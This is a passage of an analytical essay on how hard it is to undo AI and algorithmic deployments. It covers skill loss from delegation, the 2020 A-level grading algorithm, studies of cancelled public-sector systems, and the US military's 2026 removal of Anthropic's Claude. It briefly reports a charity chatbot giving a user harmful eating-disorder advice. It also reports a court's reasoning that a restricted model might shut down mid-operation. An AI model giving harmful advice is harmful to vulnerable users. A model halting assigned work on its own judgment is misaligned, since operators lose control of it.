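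The researchers simulated 100 people, assuming among other things that AI could do 70% of their tasks and was unavailable 5% of the time. Average skill settled at about 0.59 when *K* was 0.85, 0.16 when it was 0.90 and 0.05 when it was 0.95. Skill fell most steeply when *K* was around 0.85, and changing the assumptions moved that threshold to between about 0.82 and 0.92. The researchers estimated *K* by dividing AI benchmark scores by those of human experts, which put GPT-4 at 0.86 as early as March 2023.

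Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the threshold is weak. They estimated the speed of forgetting from four studies, including the colonoscopy one, but used only one measurement of decline from each, and almost any curve can fit a single point. They also fitted the model to maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation. Chatbots barely existed during that period, and many other things affect school results. They think the evidence supports the rates of forgetting, but that the threshold is still a hypothesis.

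Their claim that dependency is practically irreversible also depends on how fast people relearn. If AI disappears and people do all the work, *D* is 0 and skill grows at *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*) until it has fully recovered. Starting from no skill, people get halfway in about 4.6/*α*. Park and colleagues estimated *α* at 0.013 from national average school test scores. If that is a yearly rate, getting halfway takes about 350 years. A medical student with no experience can learn to perform colonoscopies in a few years, so the estimate is a poor guide to how quickly a hospital could retrain its doctors.

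Relearning is more likely to be slowest at the beginning, when few people can still teach. In the model, raising *ε* from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the recovery time by almost two thirds, and Park and colleagues suggest that training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships would have this effect. Regular practice without AI also preserves skill in their simulations.

### When checking stops paying

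People can also stop checking an AI system's work while they still have the skill to do it, because checking takes time that their competitors don't spend. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish whatever the other does, although both do better if they cooperate than if both are selfish. For example, two analysts who use AI to write reports can each check the results or pass them on unchecked. If both check, they get 3 points each, and if neither does, they get 1 each. If only one checks, she gets 0 and her faster colleague gets 5. Hila specifies only the order of these payoffs, but any numbers in that order lead both analysts to stop checking.

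On a larger scale Hila calls the result delegation lock-in. Careful users give up checking because most others already have, and working carefully puts them at a disadvantage. Hila adapts Arthur's formula to describe this, making the value of using AI

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*,

where *n* is the number of users, *P* the quality of the results, *C* the effort they take and *r* what each user gains from every other user. Unlike in Arthur's version, quality eventually falls as the number of users grows, because errors spread and people become worse at spotting them.

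Work can get steadily worse as more people use AI, while each of them still has good reason to keep using it. Suppose *C* and *r* are both 1, and quality starts at 10 and drops by half a point with each new user. After ten users, quality has halved to 5, but the value of using AI has risen from 10 to 15. That value keeps rising as long as each new user lowers quality by less than *r* times *C*.

Hila's model is theoretical and uses no data on how people behave. It also assumes that people do better by leaving work unchecked. If clients notice errors and leave, the careful analyst may do better instead. Hila also considers it possible that a minority of users will keep checking, or that institutions will require everyone to document where their results came from. The outcome probably depends on how quickly someone discovers the mistakes, and a wrong number in a marketing report may go unnoticed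 for much longer than a wrong drug dose.

### Buildings and power supply

A company may keep a data centre running for decades even if building it was a bad investment. Suppose one cost £1 billion to build and earns £120 million a year, with running costs of £100 million. The £20 million annual surplus would take 50 years to cover the construction cost, so the company should not have built it. But closing it would give up that surplus without recovering the £1 billion. The owner therefore keeps it open and has a strong incentive to offer computing cheaply to fill it.

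Puffert notes that this kind of persistence normally ends when the equipment wears out. It can last much longer if the parts have to fit each other. Most of the world's railways use a track width that began with horse-drawn coal carts in the north of England more than 200 years ago. The width has outlasted all the original equipment because track and wheels wear out at different times, and railways replace each to fit the other. A data centre's chips, building and power lines also wear out at different times, so at any given time it may be cheapest to replace one part and keep the rest.

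Schön and colleagues argue in general terms that AI's expensive, long-lived infrastructure and supply chains become hard to change once they exist, but they don't describe any attempt to remove them. A data centre commits its owner to computing more than to AI, because it can run other software, though perhaps less profitably. The power supply is even more adaptable, because a utility that has built a new line or power station can often sell the electricity to someone else.

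### People who gain from continuing

Some people will defend an AI system because they earn their living from it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, suggests that AI companies, their employees, service firms and infrastructure providers could form a bloc with enough money and political influence to protect AI and make further dependence seem normal. He thinks it equally plausible that people who lose work or autonomy will organise in opposition. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI.

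The people who gain from a system may be easier to organise than the people it harms. Suppose a supplier earns £1 million a year from the benefits office's system, and wrong decisions cost 10,000 claimants £200 each. The claimants lose twice as much as the supplier earns, but the supplier will send someone to argue for renewing the contract, and hardly any claimant will spend a week fighting over £200. Hila draws on the economist Mancur Olson's explanation that members of a large group each gain little from contributing and can leave the work to others.

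Large groups sometimes win, as the votes against data centres show. But those voters had a scheduled vote on a specific question, and most were deciding about future development, before many local jobs could depend on it. A claimant who objects to software the benefits office already uses may have none of these advantages.

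## What it takes to undo a deployment

Suppose a claimant spends months fighting the benefits office, and the office finally agrees to stop using its AI software. That could mean four different things. The office could switch the software off but leave it installed and ready to run again. It could replace the software with another AI system. It could remove the software and either have caseworkers do the checks or end them altogether. Or it could try to repair the damage by reopening the claims the software got wrong, refunding people and correcting whatever else the software had changed.

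Organisations often do only one of these. In August 2026 Microsoft switched off Ask Copilot, a box that a small group of users had been testing on the Windows taskbar. It replaced the ordinary search box and let them put questions to Microsoft's assistant. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature*, the company said it was disabling the box "temporarily" while it merged two Copilot apps and took in feedback. It still planned to bring the box back.

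The American company Epic replaced a system without removing AI from the task. Several hundred US hospitals used its model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After outside investigations revealed flaws, Epic released a second version that worked from different data. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) classes this as a repair, but the change repaired the software and did nothing for any patient whose sepsis the first version had missed.

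Oregon's human services department removed a tool that scored reports of possible child abuse. As far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, it did not reopen the cases that staff had closed while using the tool, so any harm the tool may have caused was not repaired. Conversely, the benefits office could refund everyone it had wrongly accused and keep using the same software.

### How an algorithm set A-level grades

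The best-known withdrawal of an algorithm, the one used to grade England's A-levels in 2020, took four days. Pupils take these exams at about 18, and most university offers depend on the results. When the government cancelled the exams because of COVID-19, Ofqual, the exam regulator, had to produce grades without them. It had adjusted grades statistically before, but it had never had to predict all of them.

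Teachers first sent in the grade they thought each pupil would have got. They also ranked the pupils in each subject from best to worst, with no ties. For every school and subject, Ofqual then worked out what share of the class should get each grade:

*P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*).

Here *C* is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years. The term *q* is the share that national data would predict for this year's class from its earlier exam results, *p* is the same prediction for the school's previous classes, and *r* is the fraction of pupils whose earlier results Ofqual had. The correction therefore raised or lowered the school's past results depending on whether this year's pupils had done better or worse at 16 than previous classes.

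In a class of 20 at a school where 10% of pupils usually got an A*, the top grade, a *q* of 25%, a *p* of 15% and an *r* of a half give a *P* of 15%. The three highest-ranked pupils therefore get an A*, and the fourth does not, whatever grade her teacher recommended. At a school where nobody had got an A* in recent years and the new class looked no stronger than the old ones, *P* was zero, so even a brilliant pupil could not get one.

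In classes of more than about 15, only the teachers' rankings of their pupils counted, not the grades they recommended. In very small classes, where the statistics were useless, the recommended grades stood. Those grades tended to be generous, and private schools have more very small classes, so their pupils benefited more often.

When the results came out on 13 August, almost 40% were lower than teachers had recommended, according to a press report cited in *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), a paper on AI in education. Pupils protested in the streets against the algorithm. On 17 August the government gave in and let pupils have the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

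People who agree that the method was unfair disagree about why. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), which shares its title with the protesters' chant, defends marking down a school's predictions if its teachers have always predicted better grades than their pupils went on to get. It attributes the unfairness to forcing each class to match its school's record in such detail, when a grade is meant to reflect what one person achieved. *Beyond "Fairness"* objects to the premise itself, and argues that testing the algorithm for equal treatment of different groups would not have solved the problem. The first explanation seems closer to the truth, because correcting for optimistic teachers uses the past to judge the teachers, whereas the algorithm used it to decide how well their pupils could do.

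### What remained after the withdrawal

*Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (2023), a set of exercises for mathematics lecturers, states that the algorithm had no impact on the grades students eventually received. That is almost right for England, though a few pupils kept a calculated grade because it was higher than their teacher's. Some others had lost university places during those four days, and universities asked them to wait a year if a popular course had since filled up. Teachers had also graded generously, so after the withdrawal about 38% of A-levels were graded A or A*, up from about 25% in 2019, which made the results hard to compare with those of earlier years.

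The claim applies less well to the students in more than 160 countries who take British A-levels. In *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) studied what happened in Bangladesh. Starting in July 2021, they interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers, nearly all of them twice, for about an hour each time and mostly in Bangla. They also had about a hundred informal conversations, and many participants showed them emails that confirmed the sequence of events.

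Bangladeshi students sat exams set by two British boards, Cambridge International and Pearson Edexcel, which cost about $574 a subject. Cambridge's procedure used the same three inputs as Ofqual's: teachers' grades, a ranking without ties and the school's past results. None of them suited Bangladesh. Students there typically do little until the last month or two and then cram, so their classwork was a poor guide to how they would have done. Few of the schools kept careful records, because records had never mattered. Some schools filled the gap with online mock exams taken from five or ten years of past papers, and many students copied from the published answers. Teachers also mark mocks harshly to make students work harder, and many wrongly assumed that the algorithm would adjust for this by raising the grades.

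Cambridge announced the calculated grades on 11 August. One teacher had 83 missed calls from students in two hours. On 17 August the board withdrew the grades worldwide and promised that nobody would get less than their teacher's grade. All 33 students ended up with the same grades or better, and most were happy with them.

But the board did not ask the teachers to grade anyone again. It gave students the grades their teachers had chosen while also having to rank them, and every teacher interviewed said they would have graded differently without the ranking. Suppose a teacher thinks two students are equally good and would give both an A. If she has to put one above the other, she may give the lower one a B so that her list looks consistent. When the board drops the algorithm, that student still has the B. One teacher called this kind of effect the ghost of the algorithm. Ehsan and colleagues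 call it the algorithmic imprint, meaning what a system leaves behind in records, habits and relationships after its owner stops using it.

The evidence that grades were altered is weaker than the teachers' unanimity suggests. They were recalling decisions from a year or more earlier, and the researchers had introduced the idea of an imprint before asking them to reflect on it. Nobody compared grades given with and without a ranking, so we can't tell how many changed, or by how much. The harsh mock marks would have pulled grades down even without an algorithm. It is clear, though, that the boards asked for the no-ties ranking because the calculation needed it, and that when they dropped the calculation they kept the grades teachers had produced alongside the ranking.

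The boards could have asked teachers for new grades without a ranking, but the teachers would have remembered the old list and, after the protests, felt great pressure to grade generously. In an interview with Georgia Tech, where he worked, Ehsan said that software does not come with an undo button just because it is software, and that people who harm a group with an algorithm should consider reparations.

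### A duty that correction does not discharge

Wong and Rieder (2025), in *After Harm*, use the Bangladesh study to argue that even a complete correction can leave part of a wrong unrepaired. Shutting a system down prevents only further damage. Reversing its decisions is meant to put people back where they were, and compensation is meant to cover the rest. Wong and Rieder think this treats harm like a billing error, because unjust treatment by an institution also damages a person's relationship with it and their standing as an equal, and compensation does not restore either.

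The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker holds that "no wrong is ever undone" and that what matters is what people do next. Her account of moral repair, which has been applied to algorithms, sets out six tasks. The first is to identify who is responsible, including developers, deployers and whoever authorised the system. Those people should then acknowledge the wrong, which may involve a public apology and an assurance that it won't happen again. The remaining four tasks are to reaffirm the standards that the system broke, restore confidence that people will keep to them, rebuild hope that those in charge deserve trust, and bring those responsible and those wronged back into a decent relationship.

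The central claim is sound, because people can wrong someone without harming her, as in the example of the borrowed bicycle. A student may still be owed an explanation after the board has fully corrected her grade, even if she has no remaining loss.

It is harder to say when the duty has been met. Wong and Rieder have serious injustice in mind, and apologizing for every misfiled email would be absurd, but they don't say how serious an injustice must be or when an institution has done enough. An agency that has read *After Harm* could also apologize sincerely and still not pay refunds, which is the opposite of what Wong and Rieder want. It therefore seems better to treat moral repair as something always owed in addition to correction and compensation.

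They also consider the objection that with complex AI nobody in particular may be to blame, and they answer that the community should then validate the victims instead. That may be all anyone can do in some cases, but in others it lets institutions off too easily. In the exam case it was clear who chose the method. England's education secretary apologised on the day of the withdrawal. In Bangladesh, the apologies came from students, who brought flowers to the teachers they had blamed, and one student complained that the boards never openly admitted they were dropping the algorithm.

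### Sixty-one cancelled systems

The exam boards were unusual in changing people's results. Two studies have collected cases of withdrawn systems, and both suggest that organisations seldom do more than remove the system.

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled, and recorded why each one ended. During 2020 they asked experts in each country for examples and searched news reports and official documents. Of the 61 systems, 33 were in North America and 10 in the UK. More than half (32) concerned policing and law, and another 12 were for detecting fraud in welfare and benefits.

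| Reason for pausing or cancelling | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The government doubted that it worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| The government was concerned about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical review by an official body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
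| Other | 5 |
| The company stopped offering it | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so a typical system had two or three reasons against it. Doubts about the results led governments to give up systems more than twice as often as worries about privacy or fairness did. Some of the 31 could be cases where an agency backed down after a protest and found it less embarrassing to say that the software didn't perform, so the counts may not mean that campaigners should talk about accuracy instead of rights.

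Only about half of the 61 cases, 31 in all, involved systems that agencies had already put into use. Eighteen of the others were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, mostly on police use of facial recognition, although Redden and colleagues could not rule out that some of those forces had already tried it. Three more systems ended during development and nine after a pilot. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, tested software that predicted burglaries, commissioned an independent review and decided against it. Of the 31 systems in use, journalists had criticised 17, and 18 ended at least partly because of an official review or a legal challenge. So agencies do withdraw systems they already rely on, but usually after outside pressure.

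Undoing a deployment can take years. Australia's "robodebt" scheme sent benefit recipients thousands of incorrect demands for repayment, and it ran for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and campaigns. Michigan's unemployment agency automatically accused people of fraud for two years, and some of them went bankrupt or lost their homes. Michigan then removed the system and returned the work to human assessors, and in 2017 the state legislature passed a law requiring staff to assess fraud by hand.

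Legal action worked well for those who could afford it. Of the ten court challenges Redden and colleagues found, eight succeeded, one was still undecided, and in the other the agency stopped the system before a ruling. The remaining nine legal actions were votes by city councils. Contracts can also complicate withdrawing a system. Indiana's automated welfare system denied thousands of people food stamps and medical benefits, but the supplier still expected the state to honour the agreement, and the two sued each other.

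### Forty campaigns

Johnson and colleagues asked how a withdrawal comes about. They took 40 cases in which critics had called for an organisation to abandon an algorithm, from chatbots to software for setting rents, and built a timeline for each from public documents. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems, and 16 were still in use. The campaigns tended to pass through six phases, though not always in order and not always all of them:

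1. Discovery. People learn that a system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh used software to predict crime for over a year before a public report revealed it.
2. Diagnosis. Critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups, researchers and nurses estimated how a proposed algorithm for allocating home care would affect 1,200 patients.
3. Dissemination. The criticism reaches a wider public, often through the press.
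4. Dialogue. The owner responds, sometimes badly. When a user reported that the chatbot of an American eating disorder charity had given her harmful advice, an executive accused her of lying, and later deleted the comment.
5. Decision. The owner keeps the system, changes it or abandons it, or a court or legislature decides.
6. Death. The organisation stops using the system and deals with the consequences, or doesn't.

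In the last phase, most organisations that abandoned a system already in use did not reconsider its past decisions. Employers, for instance, did not reassess rejected job applicants. The main exceptions were the A-level grades and a settlement in Idaho that guaranteed people their original home care budgets after an algorithm had cut them. Compensation was also rare. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family that it had falsely accused of benefit fraud, and Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care it had cut, but nothing to hundreds of others in the same position. No organisation paid for distress or humiliation alone. If Wong and Rieder are right about what institutions owe, hardly any have met that obligation.

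A system dropped in one place can also stay in use elsewhere. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the crime prediction software PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. The company still had contracts with dozens of American cities, and in 2023 a larger police supplier bought its technology. Johnson and colleagues count PredPol among the 24 abandoned systems because at least one customer dropped it.

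Johnson and colleagues identify seven factors that made withdrawal faster or slower. The most important may be whether the people affected use the system themselves. Customers notice when a chatbot insults them and can complain or leave, but people scored by an agency may not know that the score exists. Early public notice therefore helps. Missouri published its plans for the home care algorithm and dropped it before it could hurt anyone. Outside access also helps, because critics who can test a system can show what it does. In Jordan, officials would not reveal which measures of poverty an algorithm used to allocate cash assistance, and it was still running when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

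Publicity also speeds up reversal. Oregon piloted its tool for child abuse cases for four years, then halted it two weeks after an Associated Press story, once a US senator had started asking questions. Critics also did well where the owner had openly stated the system's purpose, because they could dispute that purpose as well as the system's accuracy. Laws that ban a type of system outright work much faster than lawsuits under older laws. The lawyers in Idaho spent 2,000 hours, plus over $40,000 on experts, to get their settlement.

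The seventh factor is how much else depends on the system, and it explains much of the difference between four days and four years. When a court struck down the Arkansas algorithm, officials had to scramble to replace it, which meant training human assessors. England's exam authorities already had an alternative, because they had collected a teacher's grade as well as a ranking for every pupil before running the calculation.

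### The systems nobody managed to stop

Redden and colleagues counted only systems that governments stopped, so we can't tell from their list whether those 61 are most of the systems that people objected to or a tiny fraction. These studies therefore can't serve as a guide to getting rid of an unwanted system.

The missing cases also make it hard to tell what caused the withdrawals. Journalists had investigated 24 of the 61 systems, or 39%. Suppose that governments kept another 1,000 systems in use and that journalists had investigated 390 of them. Then governments withdrew about 6% of both the investigated systems and the others, and press coverage made no difference. If journalists had instead investigated only 20 of the 1,000, governments withdrew 55% of the investigated systems and under 4% of the others, and coverage looks very important. The list of 61 is consistent with both scenarios.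 Redden and colleagues also found many of their examples by searching the news, so press coverage would be common on the list even if it had no effect.

Johnson and colleagues did better by including 16 systems that survived, which lets them compare quick withdrawals with slow or failed ones. But the 24 withdrawals among their 40 cases don't establish a 60% success rate, because they picked the cases by hand, partly for the amount of public information available. The databases they searched would not include a claimant who complained to her benefits office and got nowhere. Some withdrawals are missing too, because an official who lets a contract for bad software lapse may never announce it. The true rate could be well above or below 60%, though it is probably well below for systems that agencies use on people who don't know about them.

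A better count would start from a list of systems in use rather than from scandals. Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York publish registers of the algorithms they use, according to Redden and colleagues. A researcher could take every system on a register in one year, follow them all for five years, and record which ones drew complaints and which ones the city dropped. The existing studies also miss recent years. Redden and colleagues finished their search in September 2020. Johnson and colleagues used incidents recorded up to the end of 2023 and warn that generative AI may not follow the same pattern.

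### Fewer Copilot buttons in Windows

Microsoft's changes to Windows in autumn 2026 look at first like one of the quick withdrawals from consumer products that Johnson and colleagues describe. The company had promised to cut back the AI in Windows 11, and news came in October that it would remove eight Copilot commands. In the headline of *Microsoft recula con la IA en Windows 11*, Miranda (2026) describes Microsoft as backing down and withdrawing eight functions.

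Microsoft withdrew eight Copilot commands from the menu that appears when a user right-clicks a file stored in OneDrive, its online storage service. According to Tamindir's *Microsoft Copilot'u Windows 11'de Bir Yerden Daha Kaldırıyor* (2026), they were to disappear from mid-November. Claessens (2026), in *Microsoft continue de faire le tri dans Windows 11*, explains that the functions remain available elsewhere. Users can also still reach Copilot from the menu through a single command, "Ask Copilot", which replaces the eight, as Topedia Blog's *"Ask Copilot" replaces Copilot actions in Windows File Explorer* (2026) reports.

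This change doesn't quite fit any of the four kinds of reversal. It is closest to replacement, but the same assistant is behind the new command. Users who were tired of the clutter got much of what they wanted, but the change did almost nothing for those who didn't want Copilot near their files. As with Firefox's AI buttons, there was probably little to repair.

Microsoft didn't present the reduction in Copilot buttons as a retreat either. At the IFA electronics fair in Berlin in September, it said it wanted to build AI more deeply into Windows, as Claessens (2026) reports in *Microsoft veut moins de boutons Copilot dans Windows 11*. How deeply AI is built in matters more for reversal than the number of buttons. When Microsoft switched off the Ask Copilot box on the taskbar, the ordinary search box came back automatically because a separate team had kept developing it. An assistant built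 into the search itself would be much harder to switch off, even if it had no button.

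## The US military's removal of Claude in 2026

In 2026 the US Department of Defense had to remove Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. Claude was the first frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available, to run on the military's classified networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). Staff had built it into their work, using it to search large datasets, write software and analyse intelligence. The defence secretary gave them six months to stop using it, and they took a little over seven.

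### The dispute and the deadline

Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human intervention. The Pentagon wanted a model it could use for any lawful purpose, and argued that a supplier's restrictions could make military operations fail. Anthropic replied that its two limits were unrelated to current operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

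The contract at stake, which Anthropic announced in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million. In mid-February 2026, before the break, an official admitted to Axios that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government work.

On 27 February President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then said he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing any business with it (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). He allowed six months to move the work to another provider (Bloomberg Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight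 to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026).

A Reuters story in Air Force Times dates the formal designation to 3 March, Janes reports that Anthropic received the letter on 4 March, and the Pentagon announced the designation on 5 March. Six months from Hegseth's post ended on 27 August, and six months from 3 March ended on 3 September. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove every Anthropic product by 1 September. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) describes this as earlier than the Pentagon's deadline.

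The Pentagon missed its deadline for removing Claude. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or contracts, and he had an interest in presenting the change as a success. On 5 October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Claude. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, summarises the BBC's account that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was inside too many systems. 정 puts the delay at about two months, though the BBC's report came only five weeks after the end of August.

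The timing of Maven's move is less clear. Maven Smart System, the data company Palantir's platform for military intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, was probably the military's most important use of Claude. Michael said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The Marine Corps had indeed told Janes on 20 March that it would not use Claude in Maven. But Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that on 8 June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems. If Maven was one of those systems, "months ago" meant three months at most, and different parts of the military may have moved at quite different times.

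### Two courts

Anthropic sued, and the two rulings point in opposite directions. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, permanently blocked the designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a proper process (quoted in CDR Salamander, 2026, *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and buy from someone else (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). A week later a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

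The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic under two laws, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could hear the challenge under the second. On 25 September that court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought it reasonable to treat Anthropic's refusal as a risk, since an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. In October, 17 former national security officials urged the full court to rehear the case. They called the Pentagon's security argument a pretext and warned that the ruling would threaten all defence contractors.

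Neither ruling had much effect on the speed of the removal. Lin's came after the original six months had ended, and it didn't require the military to keep using Claude. The rulings matter more to Anthropic, which says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

### What held the work up

The military was using Claude in its operations in Iran when the ban came. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that on 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other models. The phase-out allowed the military to keep using Claude despite the blacklisting, and sources told Reuters that it was still doing so.

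Any replacement for Claude on a classified network also needed its own security approval. One expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months". Staff had to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and operators who knew what kinds of mistakes it made had to learn what kinds another model made.

Much of the work people had done with Claude also did not carry over. Maven contained prompts and workflows (automated series of tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Developers expected to lose the agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) they had made to sift through large amounts of data. The military had accumulated all this quickly, since Anthropic had announced its contract less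 than a year earlier.

Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist said that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. Although Hegseth had called his decision final, the chief information officer of another federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

Their bet was reasonable. Suppose moving a system costs an office $1 million, and starting late adds $500,000 in rushed work. An office that waits saves the $1 million if there is a settlement and pays the extra $500,000 if there isn't, so waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of a settlement is above one in three. People therefore take longer to carry out an order they expect to be reversed, even if they all intend to obey it eventually. Contractors faced a similar choice between moving quickly to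 OpenAI, Google or xAI and winding Claude down in a way that would let them return to it.

### Back to Excel

An official told Reuters that after giving up Claude, staff in some cases went back to querying large datasets manually, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. They could do so partly because the military had not used Claude long enough for their old skills to fade much.

By September the replacements had arrived, and Michael said that the military's Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok, made by xAI, much faster than either. Earlier in the phase-out, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both may have been right, because rival companies had released newer models in the meantime. But neither offered measurements, and Michael was defending his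 own department's decision.

Another official described paying for Claude privately and doing in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and the choice of model may explain little of the difference. The official complained that GenAI.mil, the department's own AI portal, couldn't build agents or work inside an inbox. Better access to the new models might close much of the gap without bringing Claude back.

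### Twelve to eighteen months, or seven

Outsiders expected the change to take much longer than it did. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. By that estimate, the military would have finished between early March and early September 2027. Counting from Hegseth's post to the BBC's report, the military took 220 days to stop using Claude, about a fifth longer than he had allowed.

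| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Six months to hand the work to another provider | Hegseth, 27 February | A little over seven months |
| More than a month to start moving operations in Iran | Stanley, 17 March | The department was still testing replacements on 8 June |
| 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement | Saunders, during the phase-out | Use of Claude ended in about seven; whether every replacement had full certification is unclear |
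| The last tenth of the work by the end of September | Michael, 10 September | The BBC reported on 5 October that use had ended |

Saunders was probably describing the ordinary procedure, whereas Vincent calls this migration "fast-tracked". The Pentagon could have hurried its own approvals. It could also have stopped using Claude before the replacement was ready and put up with the gaps, as the people using Excel did. So the 220 days measure how long the military took to remove Claude, and staff may have needed longer to get back everything they could do with it. No one seems to have published what the move cost the military, though Saunders called the cost substantial and also pointed to lost productivity.

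The outcome is also some evidence against the House committee chairs' warning that American companies would need years to remove Chinese models. The department had Claude inside many systems and changed supplier in months. But Hegseth could give orders to everyone involved, and no one has that authority over thousands of separate companies.

### Why seven months may not apply elsewhere

The military replaced Claude but kept using AI. The three companies whose models it was testing in June were all established suppliers of the same kind of product, and by February they were, in the official's words, only just behind. An agency can't change supplier in seven months if its software has no rival. The closest the military came to removing AI was using spreadsheets for some of the tasks for a while, and the official who mentioned them thought the whole change wasteful.

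Hegseth also had unusual power over the people using the system. Staff disliked the order but complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". Nobody outside the department could have given such an order. A patient or benefit claimant who wants an AI system removed must first persuade the institution, which can take years. In this case the institution itself wanted the change, and the period for removing the system began the same day.

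The military wanted to remove Claude because it found the model too restricted. Its own interest and its leaders' pride both gave it reason to do so. An agency that is pleased with its software, and whose mistakes harm other people, has no such reason to hurry, so the case is weak evidence of how fast the military would withdraw a model that worked as intended and harmed someone.

Few organisations face security reviews as strict as those for classified networks, or have to change systems during a war. An ordinary company that used Claude for customer emails could probably replace it in much less than seven months.

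Meanwhile the military came to rely more on AI in general. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that on 31 August officials announced ChatGPT and Grok were joining Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil. Michael called the earlier dependence on one model a mistake and said the priority was to have several. Having several suppliers makes it easier for the department to drop any one of them, but each new model also gives more staff a reason to build their work around AI. One official with access to the portal has told the team not to bring in any product they haven't run through AI at least once.

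## The value of waiting before an irreversible step

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon could easily have turned Claude down, but it had no obvious reason to. By February 2026 it had a reason, but Claude was inside many of its systems. David Collingridge described this pattern in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Nordmann, *A forensics of wishing*, 2010). By the time people can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

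Collingridge's dilemma of control is that a technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change, and by the time they are clear, it has become hard to change. Lock-in would matter much less if people could foresee the harms, because they would refuse the technology in time.

### Power stations and dust

Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* retells one of Collingridge's own cases, electricity forecasting. Planners fear power cuts more than waste, so they forecast demand generously and build enough large power stations to meet the forecast. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more. Suppose demand would have grown from 100 to 110 units without the extra supply, but the planners forecast 130 and the new stations draw demand up to 125. The forecast looks nearly right, so the planners make the next one the same way, and saving energy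 keeps looking riskier than it is.

Collingridge called this the hedging circle. The mistake is very hard to notice because building the power stations produces the evidence that people needed them. Likewise, if an office gives every employee an AI assistant in case they all come to need one, its work may soon be arranged so that they do.

Collingridge also studied the history of the car. In evidence to a royal commission in 1905, summarised in Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts*, a motoring official named dust as the main reason people disliked cars. Hansard (1908), the record of British parliamentary debates, shows that in July 1908 the MP Harold Cox asked the government to consider banning any car that could exceed fifteen miles an hour on the level, because fast cars stirred up dust and ruined the roads. Scientists did not trace Los Angeles smog to car exhaust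 until the 1950s. Parliament could have controlled the car easily in 1908, but its controls would have been aimed at dust.

### Does the dilemma always hold?

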